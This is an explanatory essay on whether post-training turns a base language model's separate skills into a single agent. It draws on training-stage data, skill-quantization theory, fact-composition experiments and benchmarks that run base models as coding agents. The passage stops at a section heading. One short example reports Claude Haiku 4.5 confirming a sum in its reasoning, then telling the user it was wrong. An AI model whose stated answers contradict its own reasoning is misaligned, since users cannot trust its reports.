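# Does Post-Training Turn a Pre-Trained Model's Separate Skills into One Agent?

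## Pre-training, post-training and three meanings of unity

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these networks in two broad phases. During pre-training, the network learns to continue documents from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Researchers call the result a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and carries out long tasks on a computer.

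Researchers disagree about what post-training does to the base model. One view is that pre-training produces many partial skills but no single mind, and post-training organises those skills into something that acts as an agent. In an early version of this view, from the blog Windows on Theory (2023), the pre-trained model has more than 99.9% of the intelligence but is not an agent and has no goals. The percentage is rhetorical, since there is no unit for this kind of intelligence. Testing the view requires more precise terms and a closer look at the training.

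### What each stage of training does

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Formally, as Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, puts it, a language model is a conditional distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, its numerical parameters, to lower a loss that statisticians call cross-entropy:

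$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula contains no term for truth, helpfulness or any outcome outside the text, but a model still needs considerable ability to reach a low loss. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue accurately only if it can do multi-digit multiplication.

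The Olmo 3 models illustrate the relative sizes of the training stages, because the Allen Institute for AI published their data and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) pre-trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.9 trillion tokens, then used 100 billion tokens for mid-training and 50 billion to improve its handling of longer documents.

Mid-training keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. The Olmo 3 mixture favoured mathematics, code and question answering, and the team added instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare for post-training. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 after training on less than 2% more text. The term "mid-training" is used loosely. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining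 Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pre-training data. If there is no general data, they call it continued pre-training.

Some of this data now comes from AI agents at work. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe a mixture for coding models at NVIDIA: about 41% proposed code changes with their discussions, 20% whole code repositories, 20% replayed pre-training data and 10% records of AI agents using tools. They use it in mid-training, between pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, because pre-training usually works on passages too short to hold a repository, and a very long fine-tuning stage can reduce what reinforcement learning adds later. In one trial, they fine-tuned three versions of a model identically and tested them on SWE-bench Verified,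 a set of real bug reports from open-source software. The version without mid-training fixed 59.7% of the bugs, the version with mid-training but no agent records fixed 60.5%, and the version with both fixed 63.5%, so the agent records accounted for most of the gain despite being a tenth of the mixture.

So a claim about what exists "before post-training" depends on whether mid-training counts as post-training. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* counts it as post-training. Ettinger and colleagues treat it as part of training the base model, which is the more useful convention here because the loss function has not yet changed.

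Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it is computed only on the assistant's tokens, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) specifies for a model from the earlier OLMo 2 family. Training on this loss makes the example responses more probable. The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons in writing before it answers, on about 2.25 million examples. Other language models wrote many of the responses.

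Preference tuning takes in a prompt with a better response $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse response towards the better one, relative to where it began. Ettinger and colleagues took the better responses from a model of 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model of 0.6 billion, for 200,000 prompts. More imitation of the larger model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse; the contrast between the two still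 improved it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies no example responses. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at a prompt, a program scores each attempt, and the update favours attempts that beat the group's average. In Olmo 3 the size of that push, the advantage, is

$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

For mathematics the program compares the answer with a reference, and for code it runs test cases. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts were general chat, which another language model graded, so most but not all of the training used verifiable rewards. When scoring is all-or-nothing and every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so this method needs at least an occasional success.

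The post-training stages affect benchmark scores differently. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after preference tuning and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. A longer reinforcement-learning run raised the score to 78.1%. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows exact instructions, preference tuning lowered the score from 83.9% to 80.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%. These scores don't show whether the model gained a new skill or got better at using one it already had.

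### Skills, repeated attempts and agents

A skill, for this purpose, is an ability to do one kind of task or step, measured by success on examples of it. Much then depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones for each task, and average

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

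over the tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran one base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, eight times on SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 7.4% of the bugs on an average single attempt and 24.2% at least once in eight, yet there was no bug that it fixed all eight times. Whether it "has" the skill of repairing software depends on which figure one takes.

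Elicitation makes behaviour that the model could already produce more likely or easier to obtain. Capability creation gives the model behaviour that it could not previously produce within any practical number of attempts. The two are usually told apart by measuring pass@k at large k, but Qu (2026) points out two weaknesses of this test in *Primitives and Paths*. When a task has few possible answers, lucky guesses raise the score as k grows, and no finite number of failures can show that the probability of success is zero rather than very small.

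An agent is a system that has preferences about outcomes, reasons about consequences and acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Marks and colleagues define agency similarly and add that the concept has no settled definition. Andreas uses an older scheme from philosophy, in which an agent forms intentions from its beliefs about the present state of the world and its desires about future states.

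Text that reads as though an agent wrote it is weak evidence that the model is an agent. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both, including the contradictions between them. Of the documents the network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Because the network kept to one kind of author within each document but had no consistent beliefs across documents, Andreas concludes that it can imitate an author without being one.

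### Three senses of unity

When people call a finished assistant "one agent", they may mean any of these:

- **Coordination:** the system uses its skills in the right order to finish a long task.
- **Stable persona:** the same character responds across contexts.
- **Goal coherence:** the system's preferences fit together and guide its actions consistently.

A base model working in a scaffold, the software that passes a model's actions to an environment and returns the results, plausibly has coordinated skills without one fixed character or coherent goals. Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base the opening steps of another model's work as a pattern and let it continue, without changing its weights. It fixed 34.2% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs on a single attempt, which takes some ability to find files, edit them and test the result in a workable order. *Before They Can Solve* (2026)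 gives a figure of 69.2% for the post-trained version, under a different set-up. Next-token training does not give a base model one fixed character, and the model will continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's. The claim that it also lacks coherent goals is an inference, because Qin and colleagues did not test for them.

Persona can also occur alone, at least in a minimal form. When Andreas set the encyclopedia network's internal state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of its propositions matched that author's beliefs. The network had a consistent voice, but it had no task to coordinate and no outcome to prefer.

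As an example of goals without a persona, Marks and colleagues cite networks that start from random weights and reach superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to copy. Such a network consistently plays to win but has no character. It also coordinates its moves, so it is not a pure case of goal coherence. Pure cases are hard to find because observers mostly infer a system's preferences from competent action.

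### The thesis as three claims

The view that post-training organises separate skills into one agent combines three claims:

1. The skills exist before post-training.
2. They are not yet organised.
3. Post-training organises them more than it creates them.

"Organised" can refer to coordination, persona or goals, and evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. The claims are also independent, as an experiment by Qu shows for coordination.

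Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, including at least one F and one G. Qu first trained small models with supervision on F only or on F and G separately, with or without some examples of mixed sequences. All the models then underwent the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The reinforcement learning represents post-training, and the supervised training represents everything before it.

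| Model and earlier practice | F / G alone, before RL | Sequences, pass@1 before → after RL | Sequences, pass@64 before → after RL | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B: F and G | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.000 → 0.476 | 0.000 → 0.500 | None |
| Gemma-3-1B: F, plus 300 mixed sequences | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.020 → 0.242 | Skills exist beforehand |
| Gemma-3-1B: F and G, plus 300 mixed sequences | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.987 → 0.998 | Skills not yet organised |
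| Qwen3-1.7B: F and G | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 | Post-training organises them |

The model that failed every test of G alone did apply G correctly inside some complete solutions, so the isolated test may have missed a skill the model had. A hypothetical case avoids this uncertainty. Suppose a job needs ten skills and the base model has nine of them, in no useful order. If post-training adds the tenth and arranges all ten, it has organised more than it created, even though one skill is new.

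Qwen3-1.7B performed both operations perfectly but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. Gemma-3-1B had the same practice and improved, because it already produced a few complete solutions. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning alone organises the skills, "not yet organised" has to mean that they rarely combine, since skills that never combine give it nothing to reward. The claim that post-training organises existing skills could also fail if post-training added more skills than it arranged.

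These are toy problems with known parts, whereas a real programming task has no agreed list of component skills. But the same gap between having parts and combining them appears in logic puzzles, a richer setting. Before reinforcement learning, the models in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) had learned the reasoning patterns demonstrated in their mid-training data but still had difficulty applying them in new combinations.

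Three rival views dispute different parts of the thesis.

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a pre-trained model can already simulate complete characters, each with its own beliefs and goals, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

**Post-training creates abilities.** Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach the model skills the base model lacked. Interconnects cites a mathematics model that kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples as support for this position, although Interconnects itself favours elicitation.

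**The finished model is still not unified.** Post-training makes the model look like one agent, but the underlying system can still give contradictory answers. Marks and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, told the user that the sum was incorrect, and then reversed itself.

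## How separate skills form during pre-training

The next-token loss averages over a very wide range of predictions that need different knowledge. Michaud, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that continuing a conversation between two physicists takes some knowledge of physics, just as continuing a sum takes arithmetic. Improving either prediction lowers the average. The loss doesn't directly reward a model for using one mechanism for both predictions, or penalize it for learning the same procedure twice. It favors sharing only indirectly, because a duplicate procedure takes up parameters that could have reduced the loss elsewhere.

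Much of the loss has nothing to do with missing skills, since even a perfect reader can't know which word an author will choose next. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call the remainder excess entropy and argue that it tracks a model's misunderstandings. Their example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person has no doubt about who feared violence. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69, and all of it is excess. For the size of the excess they use a published scaling law for the Chinchilla models, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

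$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.10. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold lowers the loss by 12%, to about 1.86, and halves the excess, from 0.49 to 0.25. A modest change in the loss can therefore accompany a large change in what the model can do.

### Skills learned in order of use

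Michaud and colleagues call the basic units of knowledge and skill "quanta". They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that training adds quanta in order of how useful they are for lowering the loss, and that the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law. The $k$-th quantum helps on a random prediction with probability

$$p_k = \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

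where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that each prediction relies on one quantum, and that the loss on it is $b$ before the model learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has the average loss

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

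Replacing the last sum with an integral gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

so the loss above its floor falls as a power of the number of skills. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a model needs a fixed number of examples, $\tau$, to learn a quantum, the last one it learns from $D$ examples satisfies $D\,p_n = \tau$. Then $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve.

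Michaud and colleagues checked this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the model had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

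The evidence from language is weaker. For the first six sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, the loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083; the seventh and largest did not fit the curve. At that exponent, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the remaining loss. The loss on most tokens also fell gradually across several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

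They also looked for quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly training on them would change the smallest model's weights. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a demanding test of it.

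Later work has kept the general idea but questioned whether the skills are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameter count well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps, which seems closer to published results. The overview in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that language models also learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them, based on intermediate versions of the models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the original derivation to repeated data and concludes that further passes over the same text do not add new rare skills, so a larger model's advantage depends on how much unique text it is trained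 on.

### How skills combine

Understanding most passages requires several skills at once. Arora and Goyal represent this as a graph that connects each passage to the $k$ skills needed to understand it, which they assume are selected at random. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on comprehension questions about passages that require that skill, and define competence at a pair of skills the same way, using passages that require both.

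A low average error does not settle how competent the model is at each skill, because the errors might fall mostly on the passages for certain skills. Arora and Goyal prove a limit on this concentration. Let $\theta$ be the share of passages on which the model makes a mistake. Then at least $1-\alpha$ of the skills have mistakes in at most $\beta\theta$ of their passages, wherever the mistakes lie, as long as

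$$H(\theta) < k\,\theta\,D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of skills left out of the guarantee, and $\beta$ is greater than one. $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model errs on 10% of passages and each passage needs eight skills, at least 80% of the skills have errors in at most about 31% of their passages. With sixteen skills per passage, the limit is about 24%. For a given error rate, text that needs more skills per passage gives a stronger guarantee.

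Arora and Goyal extend the result to pairs of skills by joining passages two at a time. Each double passage is twice as likely to contain a mistake, but it can be treated as containing $k$ random pairs of skills. The guarantee for single skills therefore holds for pairs once the excess loss has halved. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the excess loss takes roughly a tenfold increase in scale, and another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

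Most of these combinations cannot have appeared in training. Ten thousand skills form about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, which is about 70 times the number of tokens in the pre-training data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A model competent at even a tenth of these sets must have learned to combine skills in ways that did not appear in its training data.

This counts against the idea that pre-trained skills are wholly unconnected. But the theorem is about understanding passages like those in the training data, and it assumes that skills already appear there in random mixtures. That assumption did not hold for the models that Qu trained on the two digit operations separately, and those models rarely if ever combined the operations before reinforcement learning. Understanding a passage that needs four skills also does not show that a model can coordinate them over a long task.

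### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a useful test for fragmentation because general methods for it exist, such as the column addition that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four base models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To find which components affected the answer, they gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. In the smaller Llama 3, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

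Each of these neurons tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to properties of a single operand, such as whether it was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. Many rules each make the correct number slightly more likely, and no single rule is enough to give the answer.

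Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points out of 95, a larger drop than on other problems. They ran a similar test on versions of Pythia from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier general method.

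These models read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder to apply. Models that split numbers into digits might work differently. The researchers also defined the rule types themselves. There is some evidence of similar rules in a more recent system, Anthropic's Claude. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, cite research in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by a rule for numbers "around 40" and "around 50".

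### Facts that do not transfer

The reversal curse is a model's failure to answer a question that reverses the order in which it learned a fact. Suppose the training text includes "Ana Ruiz composed *Night Harbour*" but never mentions the piece before the composer. The model may be able to say what Ruiz composed but not who composed *Night Harbour*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed statement must follow from the original. "All sparrows are birds" does not imply that all birds are sparrows, so a model that rejects the second statement is not showing the reversal curse.

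The loss explains the asymmetry. Training on the sentence makes *Night Harbour* more probable after "Ana Ruiz composed", but it does not directly train the model to produce the composer's name after the title. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the models' errors came from word order, not from a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical. The reversal curse still appeared in these 2026 experiments when the data gave facts in only one order. In commercial models it probably matters most for obscure facts, since the web states famous ones in both orders, but the experiments did not measure how often commercial models fail.

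A model can learn two facts separately and still fail to combine them. To name the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark, for example, it must first find the country and then its capital. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial facts. The training data included every fact separately, but only some of the facts were used in two-step questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts.

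Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the network's later layers, which lacked the second fact. The network had identified the linking entity, the country in the example above, by the fifth layer, so the later layers had to look up the second fact. But when the network learned that fact in isolation, the earlier layers looked it up, and the later layers learned only to turn the result into an output token. When the researchers made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, the network succeeded on every type of two-step question.

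Sharing layers may not be enough for a model to learn to combine two facts under ordinary pre-training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained several designs to predict every token, as language models do, instead of only the answer. A standard transformer and two designs that reuse their layers answered almost no questions whose linking entity was absent from the two-step training examples. A new design, which passes the linking entity to a second round of processing as a token, did almost perfectly in two of three variants when trained only on answers. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined, although it still recalled both facts.

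These are small networks trained on artificial data, but large pre-trained models can combine some facts. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B received up to 20 pairs of items, with each pair linked by an unstated third item. It reached high accuracy on new pairs, and its internal activity suggested that it represented the unstated item first. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) distinguishes this step-by-step processing from computing the answer directly. A model that writes out its reasoning can also avoid the problem, because once it has written the country's name, it needs only one more fact to find the capital.

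The best evidence of fragmented knowledge in recent language models comes from Olmo 3. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026). They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement was true. If all the formats drew on one stored fact, a model that could retrieve the fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had broadly mastered. The model failed to do this in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that tested it, and the 32-billion-parameter model failed in 50.3% of its cases. The larger model's failure rate dropped to 33.5% under a stricter definition of knowing a fact, though fewer cases qualified.

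Elhelo and colleagues then searched four post-trained models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families for components that served one fact in one format. In one set of tests, on countries' official languages, removing these components reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. It changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by no more than 8%. This shows that some separation remains after post-training, although the formats may still share other components, since the search was designed to find specialised ones.

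### Shared parts and the general factor

The same experiments also showed that skills share some components. In the smaller Llama 3, about 45% of the neurons that mattered for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation, so more than half also served another. Elhelo and colleagues found partial overlap between the components for different formats. Facts that a model learned to produce, for example by filling in a blank, generally became available in other formats too, but facts learned in other formats became available for production less reliably.

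Zhang and colleagues found that a network at first had separate internal representations of the same linking entity, which gradually became interchangeable during training. They replaced the network's representation of the entity with one from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, the replacement usually led to a wrong answer. Later it usually did not, and the network's accuracy on new two-step questions rose at about the same time.

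Benchmark scores suggest broader sharing across skills. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the correlation with a statistical "general factor". Several researchers have run the same analysis on models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also compared models from different periods.

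| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The drop in the last row appears at the same time as models trained for long reasoning, but four models are too few to confirm a change. The number of factors also depends on the models and tests used. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

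A correlation between skills across models does not show that those skills are unified within any one model. Three models could each keep arithmetic and history in separate parts. The smallest might score 20% on arithmetic and 30% on history, the next 50% and 60%, and the largest 80% and 90%. The scores would correlate perfectly because a bigger model with more data has learned more of everything. The quantization model predicts this pattern even if no two skills share a mechanism. Krakauer mentions that scores also correlate because companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text.

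To test whether a model is unified, researchers have to change one part of it and see what else changes, as Elhelo and colleagues did. A weaker general factor therefore would not show that individual models had become more fragmented, since companies might just have begun to specialise in different things.

### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. In these, a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms (fractured), and mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another (entangled). The opposite, a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts separate.

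Their main experiment compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. The second has the same architecture, but the researchers started it with random weights and trained it to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

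The two pictures are practically identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the rest, while in the trained network it appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network altered recognisable features, such as how far the mouth opened, but in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other images, and the trained networks were still disordered when they used a more common type of artificial neuron.

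They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The Picbreeder images that the skull evolved from were symmetrical before they looked like a face, so later features could build on the symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse.

The skull networks show that networks with very different internal organisation can behave identically, and that holds at any scale. But they are a poor guide to how fractured a language model is, because each network learned only one image. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on trillions of skulls would force a network to discover symmetry. The networks they compare also differ in several ways at once, including the search method, how the network grew and the human choice of images.

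Their examples from language models are weak evidence of fracture. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, and GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the words in those positions in a sentence. Each task had three trials, and the word task is harder because the replacements can break the grammar. The arithmetic and Olmo 3 studies are stronger evidence because they examine language models in much more detail. Training can repair fracture in at least one case, since the entity representations in Zhang and colleagues' network became interchangeable with more training on the same data.

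## Base models run as agents before post-training

A network built from many narrow rules could still use its skills in a workable order. The direct way to test this is to give a base model a long task and watch what it does. Researchers long thought this impractical because scaffolds for coding agents depend on instructions, chat formatting and strict tool-calling rules, which base models follow poorly. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) called running base models on whole agent tasks "not feasible". A year later, almost the same group did it with a method named ASAP.

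### Predicting agents from fixed questions

Researchers usually asked base models questions about agent work instead of running them as agents. *APTBench* turns records of successful work by people and AI agents into 5,982 questions. For example, the model sees the first steps of a software repair and has to write the next command or pick the best next plan from a list. Ordinary tests had predicted agent performance poorly. Six base models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. The *APTBench* scores tracked the post-trained results much more closely.

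The answers also show that a base model's skills can be uneven. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base chose the right plan for installing software 75% of the time, but picked out the faulty code in a buggy file only 22% of the time.

Fixed questions can miss an ability, though. The largest GLM-4.5 base model scored zero at writing the next command in a repair, a task scored as correct only if the answer exactly matches the recorded command. But under ASAP, GLM-4.5-Base repaired 16% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the fixed questions are also faulty. *Before They Can Solve* reports an audit of 1,682 questions, which found some whose marked answer was wrong or was not the only correct one.

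*Before They Can Solve* tests base models on a task closer to real work. It took successful bug repairs by fully trained agents and reran the tests after every code change to find the first one that fixed the bug. It then gave a base model everything before that change and had it finish the repair. Ranking ten base models by the share of repairs they completed at least once in 16 attempts gave almost the same order as ranking their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.988. For HumanEval, which tests writing single short functions, the correlation was −0.394.

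Predictions of this kind work better for comparing different models than for comparing versions of one model. Singhal and colleagues tracked four such measures while mid-training a model at NVIDIA. One measure, the share of files the model could reconstruct exactly from their editing history, rose from 0% to 26.8%. All four improved, but none followed the results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide the choice of training data.

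*PACE* (2026) predicts scores on four agent benchmarks to within 3.8 points on average, using 100 questions that involve no agent work. A test can therefore predict agent scores without resembling agent work, so a base model's high score on such a test doesn't show whether it can find a fault, edit the code, check the result and stop.

### How ASAP works

ASAP stands for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. Qin and colleagues treat an agent's work as a document for the base model to continue, and they leave its weights unchanged. A run on one bug goes as follows:

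1. The scaffold sets out the task as a structured log. Each step has a heading for the model's reasoning, then a command between one pair of tags, then the computer's response between another pair.
2. The log opens with three steps that a post-trained model took on the same bug. They typically list the repository's files or open some that may be relevant. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps did not contain the fix, and they gave every base model the same opening for a given bug.
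3. The base model writes its reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the response to the log and asks the model to continue.
4. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the scaffold refuses once and adds a short hint that it should make an edit first. If the model repeats a command without making progress, the scaffold adds one hint to try something else. A second failure of the same kind ends the run.
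5. The run otherwise ends when the model submits or reaches 30 steps. The benchmark's own tests then decide whether the bug is fixed.

Qin and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the runs differed.

The layout of the log has a large effect on performance. On a sample of 100 bugs, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed 33% on an average attempt with the standard layout, which combines Markdown headings and XML tags. It fixed 27% with XML alone, 22% with Markdown alone, and 4% when every step had to be in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs. The weights were the same throughout, so most of the difference between 4% and 33% comes from how easily the model could express its abilities in each layout.

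### Results for six base models

Qin and colleagues tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research done by searching documents. All figures except the counts in the fourth column are percentages.

| Base model | SWE-agent, pass@1 | SWE-agent, pass@8 | Bugs fixed in all eight runs (of 500) | OpenHands, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench, pass@1 | BrowseComp-Plus, pass@1 |
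|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

Every model completed some tasks in every setting. The same two models led on all three benchmarks, which suggests that part of the ability carries over from repairing software to searching for information. Scores also depended on the scaffold. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by three.

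### What eight runs reveal

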